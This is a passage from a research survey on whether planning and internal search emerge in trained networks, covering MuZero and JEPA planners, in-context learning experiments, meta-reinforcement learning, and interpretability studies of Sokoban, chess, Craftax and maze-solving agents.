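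Most of the benefit of MuZero's search came during training, where the same study separated two effects. With one-step lookahead, the median score was 46.7% of full MuZero's. Using deeper search only to improve the policy's training targets raised it to 68.5%, and using deeper search only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Searching two steps ahead was often enough to train a good policy, even for Go. Search at test time added an average of 7.4 percentage points, but very large searches lost part of that gain. The objective never changed, so these figures don't measure how well search compensates for a policy trained for an old objective.

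A planner can fail when the dynamics change, even if it has the correct objective. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) changed how simulated bodies and objects responded to actions, for example by delaying the controls, but kept each task's scoring the same. With its old world model, the planner averaged 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it kept updating the model from its observations over 500 episodes, its best average score was 0.678. This updated planner also did better than a pretrained policy that kept learning over the same number of episodes, even though only the policy received the true rewards.

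### New tasks from camera images

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) tested planners on more varied objectives in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*. The benchmark has 12 tasks for three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. Agents see only camera images. They first explore for up to 2 million frames without task rewards, then get 100,000 frames to learn a task such as running, jumping or reaching a target.

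In one experiment, Rajeswar and colleagues skipped the second stage. The agent learned in advance to predict the task's rewards from its exploration data, which broke the benchmark's rules, and then planned with that reward predictor and its world model. The planner generally performed poorly. It did better than an agent trained on the task for 100,000 frames with no earlier exploration, but much worse than the same planner after 100,000 frames of further training on the task.

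Planning also did worse than an actor-critic, an agent with a learned policy and a learned value function, especially for the four-legged robot. But the actor-critic had learned from 100,000 frames of the new task, while the planner without further training had learned from none. The experiment therefore shows that a reusable world model was not enough for good performance on these tasks, but not that a stored policy would have handled the new objective better without retraining.

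The same study also shows which parts of an agent remain useful when its objective changes. The agents first explored, earning rewards for finding unfamiliar situations, and then had to earn task rewards.

| Part kept from exploration | Effect on learning the new task |
|---|---|
| World model | Largest improvement |
| Policy | Slightly helpful for the walker, very helpful for the four-legged robot, harmful for the arm |
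| Value function | Consistently harmful |

The old value function estimated how much novelty the agent would find, which is a different quantity from the new reward and on a different scale. The old policy was more useful because varied leg movements also help a robot learn to walk. The arm earned rewards only near a target, and the old policy's tendency to move it far from its starting point often made the target harder to find.

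The best agent combined planning with retraining. It kept the world model, learned a new value function, and planned using both random action sequences and ones its policy proposed. Adding this planner to an agent that already kept only carefully selected parts raised its score from 83.07% to 88.86%, where 100% is the score of agents trained separately on each task for 2 million frames. A different exploration method brought the score to 93.59%. On this benchmark, planning helped most when added to a policy learned for the new objective.

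### Recent planners with learned world models

Most recent robot planners take a picture of the desired result as their objective, so a user can change the goal by supplying another picture. Like Sobal's planner, many use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an encoding of the next image instead of its pixels.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) demonstrates a planner changing goals without retraining. The planner controlled real robot arms in two laboratories, neither of which supplied training data for the task. To pick up an object and place it somewhere else, it received three goal pictures in turn, and worked toward the first for four time steps, the second for ten and the third for four. However, every goal was an arrangement of the arm and objects that a picture could show.

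This flexibility requires planning time before each action. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the robot version of V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for planning by generating pixels. At 16 seconds per action, planning the 18 steps would take nearly five minutes. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trains similar predictors on much more data from several kinds of robot, but still searches for a sequence of actions at every step.

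Success rates have risen on some tasks. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% for moving between two rooms, 98% for pushing a T-shaped block into place and 87% for moving a cube. On a set of robot-arm tasks, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports 86.1%, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing V-JEPA 2.1's predictor, while keeping its encoder and its measure of distance to the goal, raised its success rate to 58.3%. A better world model can therefore make a planner much better at pursuing an objective it could already express.

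Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, replaced part of the search in planners that work at several time scales and improve their plans by repeated small adjustments. With the original planners, episodes took as long as 92.5 seconds on average, and the adjustments took up about 97% of the time on long tasks. The researchers trained networks to propose complete plans and used the unchanged world model only to pick the best, for example from 32 proposals at the top level. Episodes became about 10 to 19 times faster on long tasks and about three times faster on a short one, and success rates rose by as much as 33.3 percentage points.

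The new system can still accept a new goal picture, but its proposals come from networks trained to reach such pictures. If someone reversed the sign of the cost, as Sobal and colleagues did, the world model could still pick the proposal that ended farthest from the goal, but all 32 proposals might head toward it. The faster system would probably need new proposal networks, while the slower one could search for a different plan immediately.

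### Why planners fail on new objectives

A planner looks for the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to select plans that its model overrates. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. A plan that is truly better by 2 could still score lower.

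In *WARP-JEPA*'s block-pushing task, plans found by repeated adjustment had a lower predicted cost than plans from a learned network (16.9 versus 73.7) but succeeded in fewer episodes (42% versus 48%). The adjusted plans were also less like the recorded demonstrations, and the model may be less accurate for unfamiliar actions. A new objective increases this risk because it may require actions that were rare in the training data.

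Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that shows how much different errors can matter. If $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in predicted rewards, $\epsilon_P$ is the largest error in predicted transitions, and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most

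$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P.$$

With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, a reward error of 0.01 can change the value by up to 0.2. A transition error of 0.01 can change it by up to 3.8, because a wrong prediction about the next state also affects everything predicted after it. These are worst cases, and a planner with a short horizon would accumulate less error.

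Training the model to make better predictions doesn't always fix this. In *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) note that a planner observes the results of only the actions it takes. It can learn to predict those results perfectly and still be wrong about the action that would have reached the goal. They added a preference for optimistic predictions about reaching the goal to their model updates. In tests with altered images, objects or physics, this raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for updates based on prediction alone.

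A short horizon causes a different problem when the goal is too far away for any plan to reach, because the planner then has to choose the most promising intermediate state. Distance between encoded pictures can be misleading here, because a point just behind a wall may look close even if the route through the door is long. A learned estimate of reachability can fix this, as in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, but it wouldn't help with an objective such as running fast, which would need a different estimate.

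Rewards are hardest to predict when they are rare. An arm that has seldom touched the target has few examples of where the reward is, and a planner can't search for a reward that its model doesn't predict. Rajeswar and colleagues found that agents learned the arm tasks better if they were trained to predict the rewards during exploration. This made little difference for the walker and the four-legged robot, whose rewards vary with almost every movement.

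Finally, good plans are hard to find for bodies with many moving parts. Suppose an action works only if each motor is set in the correct half of its range. About 125 of 500 random actions will work with two motors, but only one in 4,096 will work with 12, so 500 samples will usually contain none. Planners improve their samples over several rounds, but they need some promising samples to start from. A learned policy can provide these, which may explain why the actor-critic had its largest advantage on the four-legged robot. Planning can still succeed with a perfect simulator and enough time, as it did with Meta Motivo's simulated body.

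### Matching data and computation

The main comparisons differ in what they changed and in what they gave each method.

| Comparison | What changed | Training data | Computation while acting | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobal and colleagues, reaching points | Location of the goal | Same | About 100 times more for the planner | Policies |
| Sobal and colleagues, avoiding a pursuer | Kind of objective | Same | About 100 times more for the planner | Planner |
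| Sobal and colleagues, new mazes | Layout | Same | More for the planner | Planner |
| Rajeswar and colleagues, no further training for the planner | Reward | 100,000 more frames for the actor-critic | More for the planner | Actor-critic |
| *WARP-JEPA* | Goal picture | Same world model, with extra training for the proposal networks | About 3 to 19 times more for the planner | Learned proposals |

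Even when planners and policies were trained on the same data, they were not always tuned equally. In the two-room environment, Sobal and colleagues tuned the planner's training settings for each dataset but left most of the policies' settings at their defaults. This could have favored the planner on poor data, but it also makes the planner's last place on good data more convincing.

The difference in computation matters more for the hypothesis about changing objectives. A 200-step episode took 13.44 seconds with the planner and 0.12 seconds with a typical policy. Suppose an agent spent an hour training a new policy inside the planner's world model after the objective changed from reaching to avoiding. If the policy then worked as well as the planner, it would make up for that hour after about 270 episodes. The planner would take less time overall only if the objective changed again before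 then, but it could start avoiding the pursuer immediately.

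## Training experiments that vary the number of tasks

In the benchmark comparisons, designers decided beforehand which agents would have a planner. Researchers can also vary the tasks a network trains on and observe which kind of solution it learns without a built-in planner. Several of these experiments use in-context learning, in which a network adapts to a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. For example, a language model that reads a list of English words with their French translations can translate the next word on the list. The training objective for these networks is always accurate prediction, so giving them a new task is only roughly equivalent to giving an agent a new objective.

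### From stored tasks to a general formula

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict weighted sums. Each task is a set of eight hidden weights. The network reads eight numbers and predicts their weighted sum, which includes some random noise. It gets 16 examples in a row from the same task and predicts each answer before reading it. The researchers drew fixed sets of tasks from a bell curve, ranging from a few dozen tasks or fewer to about a million, and picked one task at random from the set for each training sequence.

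A network can do this well in two ways. It can store the training tasks and judge which of them best fit the examples, or it can calculate new weights from the examples with a formula called ridge regression. If $w_i$ are the weights of training task $i$, $E_i$ is that task's total squared error on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the two estimates are

$$\hat w_{\text{stored}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

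where $X$ holds the inputs and $y$ the answers. The first is the best possible method for the training tasks, and the second is the best for all tasks from the bell curve.

Suppose each task has a single weight, the only training tasks have weights −1 and 1, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, as in the experiment. Suppose also that every input is 1 and every noise draw happens to be zero.

| True weight | Examples | Estimate from stored tasks | Estimate from ridge regression |
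|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in training) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 (new) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Using the stored tasks gives the better estimate when the task is familiar, but if the task is new, more examples only move that estimate closer to the wrong weight.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved as if they were choosing among stored tasks, and they did badly on new ones. With more tasks, they came closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained the transformers on more sequences from the same tasks, expecting them to rely more on stored tasks. The transformers did so when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, the extra training brought them closer to ridge regression, and they solved new tasks about as well as possible.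 By then they had seen each training task thousands of times, and they could have reached a lower training loss by using stored tasks.

At intermediate numbers of training tasks, the network did better on new tasks than a version of the stored-task formula that replaces each task with a cloud of similar tasks, even with the best cloud size. This suggests that its performance on new tasks isn't just the result of limited capacity making it remember the training tasks imprecisely. Capacity still seems to matter, since a smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold rose only moderately for harder tasks, roughly doubling each time the number of weights in a task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The number of stored examples needed to cover the space of possible tasks would grow exponentially with the number of weights.

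This experiment separates how often tasks change from how many there are. Each sequence used a randomly chosen task, so even with 64 tasks, the next sequence had a different one 98% of the time. The general solution therefore came from the large number of different tasks rather than from constant switching.

The general solution, ridge regression, isn't search, because it calculates its answer directly without comparing candidates. The stored-task formula looks more like search, because it scores every task in memory against the examples. More varied training can therefore move a network away from comparing candidates, although both formulas describe the network's predictions and its internal calculation may differ.

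### General solutions that fade

How long a network trains also affects which solution it learns. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight labeled images and then one unlabeled image for the network to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the unlabeled image, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

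To see which method a network was using, Singh and colleagues gave two classes new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each test sequence. Only a network that read the labels from its input could do better than chance. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later fell, while the training loss kept improving. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. An earlier study missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

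Copying lasted longer when there were more classes. In one comparison of two 256,000-image training sets, a network trained on 12,800 classes of 20 images relied on copying more strongly and for longer than one trained on 1,600 classes of 160. The researchers suggest this may be because each class comes up less often. That would fit the break-even formula, since a stored label is more useful the more often the network uses it.

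The result is close to what the hypothesis predicts for fixed objectives, although copying a label isn't search either. The labels never changed during training, and the network eventually relied on stored ones. The result also shows that the solution researchers find can depend on when in training they examine the network. A penalty on large weights seemed to keep the copying ability from fading for as long as the experiments ran, but networks trained with the penalty stored few labels or none. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, which both copy and store information.

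### Simplicity against fit

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both results as a tradeoff between how well a method fits the training data and how complex it is. The researchers trained transformers on regression, classification and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. In the urn task, a memorizing method estimates which of the training urns the balls came from, while a generalizing method counts the balls of each color so far. The memorizing method predicts the training data better but is more complex, because it includes a description of every training urn.

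They model a network's behavior as a mixture of the two methods. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much better memorizing fits the training data, and $C$ is a penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimate $C$ from how far they can compress each method's code and data. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly training adds evidence. Early in training, $C$ outweighs the evidence and the network generalizes. The evidence keeps growing while $C$ stays the same, so the network eventually memorizes.

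Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma\Delta L$ is 1. If $C$ is 100, the network crosses over to memorizing after 10,000 steps, and if $C$ is 200, it takes 40,000. Adding tasks can also reduce $\Delta L$, because a large set of stored tasks gives nearly the same predictions as the general method. If $\gamma\Delta L$ falls to 0.5 while $C$ is 200, the crossover takes 160,000 steps. The crossover time can therefore grow much faster than the number of tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues found this trend in their urn experiments.

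With three constants fitted for each kind of task, the model predicted the networks' outputs very accurately, explaining about 97% of the variation in regression. It assumes that a method's compressed size reflects how hard it is for a transformer to carry out, which the researchers consider a serious limitation. They also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. In the urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly toward memorizing. If this also holds for regression, the threshold partly depends on how long the networks were trained. But the switch to memorizing may never happen where the two methods make almost the same predictions.

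These results support the premise of the argument that training favors search because one search procedure is shorter than a long list of policies. The networks learned the simpler method first, even when storing tasks would have given a lower loss. But the results also suggest that the advantage of simplicity can disappear with longer training, and wider networks memorized more. Search would also have to compete with other short procedures, such as counting balls or calculating a regression, which the networks learned in these experiments.

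### Agents trained on changing rewards

For agents, researchers call the same approach meta-reinforcement learning. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks on series of related problems. These networks carry information from one step to the next, and each received its last action and reward as inputs. The model-free training method adjusted a policy and value estimates without using a world model. The researchers then froze the weights, so any further learning had to take place in the network's activity.

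One experiment used the two-step task, which distinguishes planning from stored values by how an agent responds to a reward after an unusual transition. Each first choice led to its usual place, X or Y, 75% of the time. One place gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better place changed at random between episodes. The transition probabilities stayed fixed. The trained network's choices matched the pattern for planning, even though its training method did no planning.

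An agent could also produce this pattern by storing a first choice for each of the task's two possible objectives, "X is better" and "Y is better". It would then only have to work out which objective applies. A single win at X raises the probability that X is better from 50% to 90%, however the agent got there. If it reached X by an unusual transition, it switches to the first choice that usually leads to X, as a planner would. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern has other interpretations.

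Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, found the planning pattern again in eight separately trained networks. They also simulated an agent that infers which place is better and then looks up stored values, and it earned about as much reward as a planner. They mainly propose that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to become a faster learning system of its own. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* reports some evidence in mice for both the slow and the fast learning. The mice needed changes to the connections in one prefrontal region to get better at a task across sessions, but expert mice could still learn within a session without those changes.

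Another of the 2016 experiments shows how a fixed rule can look like planning. The network had 11 options and five tries. One of the first ten options gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the amount showed which option gave 5. The trained network tried the eleventh option first, giving up some immediate reward for information, and then chose the best option every time. A planner would do the same, but the network needed only the rule "try option 11, then the option it points to", because the eleventh option had this role in every episode.

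The networks also learned to deal with different rates of change. The chances of winning changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others, and each network had to infer the rate from its rewards. When the chances changed quickly, it gave more weight to recent rewards, which is sensible and doesn't require search. Because every network trained on both rates, the experiment can't show whether a faster rate would have produced a different kind of solution.

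These networks also learned something less general than it may appear. Some trained on pairs of options whose chances of winning always added up to 100%, so a loss on one was evidence that the other was more likely to win. When the two chances were independent, these networks did worse than a network without this training.

A preference for simple solutions does not always favor planning. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a network with two pathways, in which training pushed one pathway toward a simple default policy. In the two-step task, the default policy showed the pattern expected from stored values, while the policy that departed from it to reach goals showed the pattern expected from planning.

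### A much larger range of tasks

Two possible reward assignments are few enough for an agent to store. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) instead trained an agent called AdA on a vast range of simulated three-dimensional tasks. With its weights frozen, AdA could solve new tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people. It experimented, kept using what worked, and could also learn from a demonstration.

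The team attributes this to a large, varied and smoothly connected set of tasks, a network with a large memory, and a curriculum that favored tasks at the limit of the agent's ability. AdA is good evidence that varied training can produce a general way of adapting, but weaker evidence about changing objectives, because the unfamiliar tasks differed in how their worlds worked as well as in their objectives. An agent can also adapt without simulating a plan, by exploring, remembering what succeeded and repeating it, and we can't tell from AdA's success how much it does this and how much it plans.

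### Information with no use during training

An agent trained for a single objective may not learn something that a later objective needs. Psychologists have studied this question in rats since Blodgett's experiments in 1929. Rats in a maze seemed to learn things that were irrelevant to their current goal and use them later, an ability now called latent learning.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that artificial networks often fail to reuse information in this way. What a network learns in its weights can remain tied to the task or format in which it was learned. They propose adding episodic memory, a store of past experiences that the network can retrieve later.

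Suppose an agent passes a water bowl on every trip to its food. If only food earns reward, training does not favor weights that encode the water's location. If the agent later needs water, it could still find the bowl by using a stored record of one trip. Without that record, a planner whose world model leaves out the water, as MuZero's might, may do no better than a stored policy.

Episodic memory doesn't imply planning either, because an agent can retrieve an experience whether it relies on stored values or search. *Been There, Done That* (2018) gave a meta-reinforcement learning agent an episodic memory and tested it on a two-step task with cues that linked the present round to an earlier one. An agent could use its memory of the earlier round to repeat an action that was rewarded, or to work out which action now leads to the rewarding place.

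### An experiment that varies only how often rewards change

None of these experiments isolates how often the objective changes. The 2016 two-step experiment comes closest, because it kept the transitions fixed and changed only the rewards. But it had just two reward assignments and one rate of change between episodes, and the researchers used only behavior to test for planning.

A direct test would use one maze for every agent, with the same network, the same training method and the same total amount of training. Each agent would receive the current rewards as an input, so that none had to discover them. The researchers would vary how long each objective lasts and, separately, how many different objectives there are. With 100 million training steps, the four groups might look like this:

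| Different objectives | Steps before a change | Changes in training | Total steps per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | About 1 million | 10 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | About 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | About 1 million | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | About 1,000 | 100,000 |

Within each pair of rows, the agents practice the same objectives for the same total time, and only how often the objectives change differs. If frequent change selects for search, search should be more common in the groups whose objectives change every 100 steps. If variety matters more, search should be more common in the groups with 1,000 objectives. Search may also appear only when there are many objectives and they change often.

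This design requires training on the objectives in order. Many training methods mix experience from different episodes in each update, which would give the two groups with 1,000 objectives much the same mixture, however long each objective had lasted. With ordered training, an agent with 100,000 steps per objective might relearn its policy each time, overwriting the old one. An agent with only 100 steps would have to adapt through its network's activity, because its weights change too slowly. This is one way in which how often objectives change could itself matter, but the faster adaptation might still be a lookup among stored policies.

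After training, the researchers would freeze the weights and set rewards whose best route isn't part of the solution to any training objective. A goal-conditioned policy or stored predictions of future visits might still succeed, so they could also give the network extra computing steps before it acts and check whether these help more on longer routes. They would also need to look for predictions of future positions in the network's activity, and change them to see whether its choices change too. The maze should contain useful shortcuts, such as corridors that lead toward most goals, so that heuristics can compete with search.

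## Studies of search inside trained networks

Researchers have looked for plans inside a few trained networks that were built without a planner. Most of these networks play Sokoban, chess, a maze game or a survival game, and a few write verse. Each game had one fixed objective, so these studies can show whether internal search appears under a fixed objective, but not whether changing objectives would make it more common.

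### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes when it processes an input. They vary with the input, while the weights stay the same. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as where an agent will go next. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

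A probe can predict an agent's actions from its activations even if the agent doesn't plan. Suppose a household robot washes dishes whenever it sees dirty ones. A probe on its activations would predict the dishwashing almost perfectly, but so would a probe on the camera image, and the robot might have no plan. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one trained on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights.

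A network may contain information that it never uses. To test whether it uses a piece of information, researchers change some activations and check whether the behavior changes as expected. They can set an activation to zero, add a pattern that a probe has learned to recognize, or copy in activations from a different input. They can also edit the weights.

A plan can control a network's behavior without coming from search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network that stored one route for each kind of position would have plans but wouldn't search.

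### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The objective is the same in every level, and the training set used by Taufeeque and colleagues has 900,000 levels.

The agent in these studies learned by model-free reinforcement learning, and its designers gave it no world model or planner. Its network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. The network can therefore repeat a computation without learning a separate copy of it. *Searching for Search* described the need for separate copies as a difficulty for transformers.

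In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own path. Both kinds did far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the level. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, so the agent was apparently improving its plan.

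Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' pattern for "never" to the short route and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long route. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Adding random patterns of similar size worked at most about a third of the time.

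Those levels were handmade and simple. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult ones, and their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's action to match in 49% of cases. The rate was higher, 82.5%, when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, because the agent tended to resist pushes that would get a box stuck.

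They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles before starting. Its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times, so it seems to have learned to delay irreversible moves while it computed. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. Bush and colleagues found that, during the first 50 million steps of training, this benefit from waiting appeared at about the same time as the plans.

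### Searching from both ends

Bush and colleagues saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which saves work by running two searches that meet in the middle. On an open grid, 221 squares lie within ten steps of a box, but at most 121 lie within five steps of either the box or a target ten steps away.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the mechanism in the network's weights. The network's activations form grids that match the board, and in many of these grids a high number means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from that square. A route that goes down twice and then right twice appears as two high numbers in a "down" grid and two in a "right" grid. Erasing the contents of 59 of these grids cut the share of levels solved by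 57.6%, while erasing the contents of 37 grids of other kinds cut it by 10.5%.

The network starts by marking short segments that lead away from boxes and toward targets. Small sets of weights then extend each segment, usually in a straight line. Walls add negative numbers that stop a segment from passing through. The same weights also carry negative numbers back along a segment, so a route that runs into an obstacle fades and another can replace it. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

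If one route to a target has 10 squares and another has 14, and the network extends each route by one square from both ends per round of computation, the two halves of the shorter route meet after five rounds and the halves of the longer route meet after seven. The shorter route therefore becomes strong first and suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is how the network favors short routes, since the activations don't seem to measure length. The training reward, by contrast, subtracts 0.1 for every step. The network therefore evaluates routes in a way that is similar to its training objective but not the same.

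This is good evidence of internal search, although the network compares parts of routes by their activation strength instead of scoring complete plans. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained independently. The method also works beyond the training levels. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

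These interventions changed the agent's route to the same targets but did not give it a new objective. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The network can handle targets in new places because its input image shows where they are. But nobody showed that it could search for a way to meet a different objective, such as keeping every box off the targets.

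### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero's policy network also has a fixed objective and encounters a huge variety of positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a 109-million-parameter version without the tree search normally used with it. The network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether squares involved in future moves had a special role.

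The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position that greatly affected the network's output but had little effect on the weaker one's. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original.

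In one of the later layers, doing this to the square of the third move reduced the odds of the right first move enough to lower its probability from, say, 50% to 13%. Doing it to the most important other square, excluding the first move's square and the one that had been changed, would lower the same 50% to about 37%. The network also has a component that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type in the network, greatly reduced the odds of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

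Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several. They also selected complicated puzzles, so the network may rely on simpler heuristics in other positions.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles to look for signs that a network considers alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move, counting both players' turns, although probes predicted it poorly. The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position, so it looks less uniform than the one in the Sokoban agent.

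Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the move the same network would have chosen had it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong, even though the signs of look-ahead were still there. In 87.3% of these puzzles the right line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers reduced the later layers' bias toward safe play, the network solved 71.7% of them.

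This matters for the proposal to give an internal search a new goal, because even if someone could change what the chess network looks ahead for, preferences it had learned for ordinary chess might still override the result. The network is also a special case because it learned from games and move choices produced by tree search. Its look-ahead may partly imitate a search that designers had already written, whereas the Sokoban agent had no such example to imitate.

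The results from Sokoban and chess are evidence against the strong claim that internal search requires changing objectives. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that varied situations could be enough to produce it. Both games have too many positions to memorize, and a move that looks good at first often turns out badly.

### Changing the goal inside an agent

Bush then tested whether an agent with many subgoals would have a search that could be directed at any of them. *Searching for Goals* describes an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and earns rewards for completing a series of achievements. Bush chose the game because it seemed likely to encourage long-range reasoning about different goals. The agent was a transformer with about five million parameters and a memory of past observations,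 and it trained for a billion steps.

Probes on the activations of an agent in Craftax predicted its likely subgoals accurately, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' patterns to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to the weights. He then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to earn as much under the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

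Bush interprets this as strengthening the agent's existing reflexes. On this reading, the cow weights make the agent more inclined to attack cows it comes across, without any long-range plan to find them. But he considers the results inconclusive, because the agent might instead use the weights to evaluate actions against a goal. The reward it earned can't distinguish between these explanations, since an agent that attacked every cow in view could do well with or without a plan.

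The weights also seemed to be tied to particular goals, and Bush did not find a common set that could be used for every goal. This is closer to what critics of general search predicted than to a single mechanism that is given different goals. Each new goal also took further training, with 5% as many steps as the original agent needed.

An agent in a simpler game was easier to redirect. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, so it had evidently learned two goals that always coincided in training.

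Eleven grids of activations about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. Raising a single number in one grid, out of 32,768 activations at that point, often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze. The agent's typical probability of taking each correct step on the direct route to a chosen square, averaged over all squares, was 0.647 with one grid edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Even at 0.695, an agent has less than a 3% chance of taking ten correct steps in a row, although it can recover from a wrong one.

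Control was weaker for squares far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues were studying goals and did not test for search. Their agent may work like a goal-conditioned policy that takes the cheese's position as its goal, in which case changing that input would redirect it without any search.

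### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans ahead, even though language models produce text one word or piece of a word at a time. The report appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on network internals. The researchers gave the model a first line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

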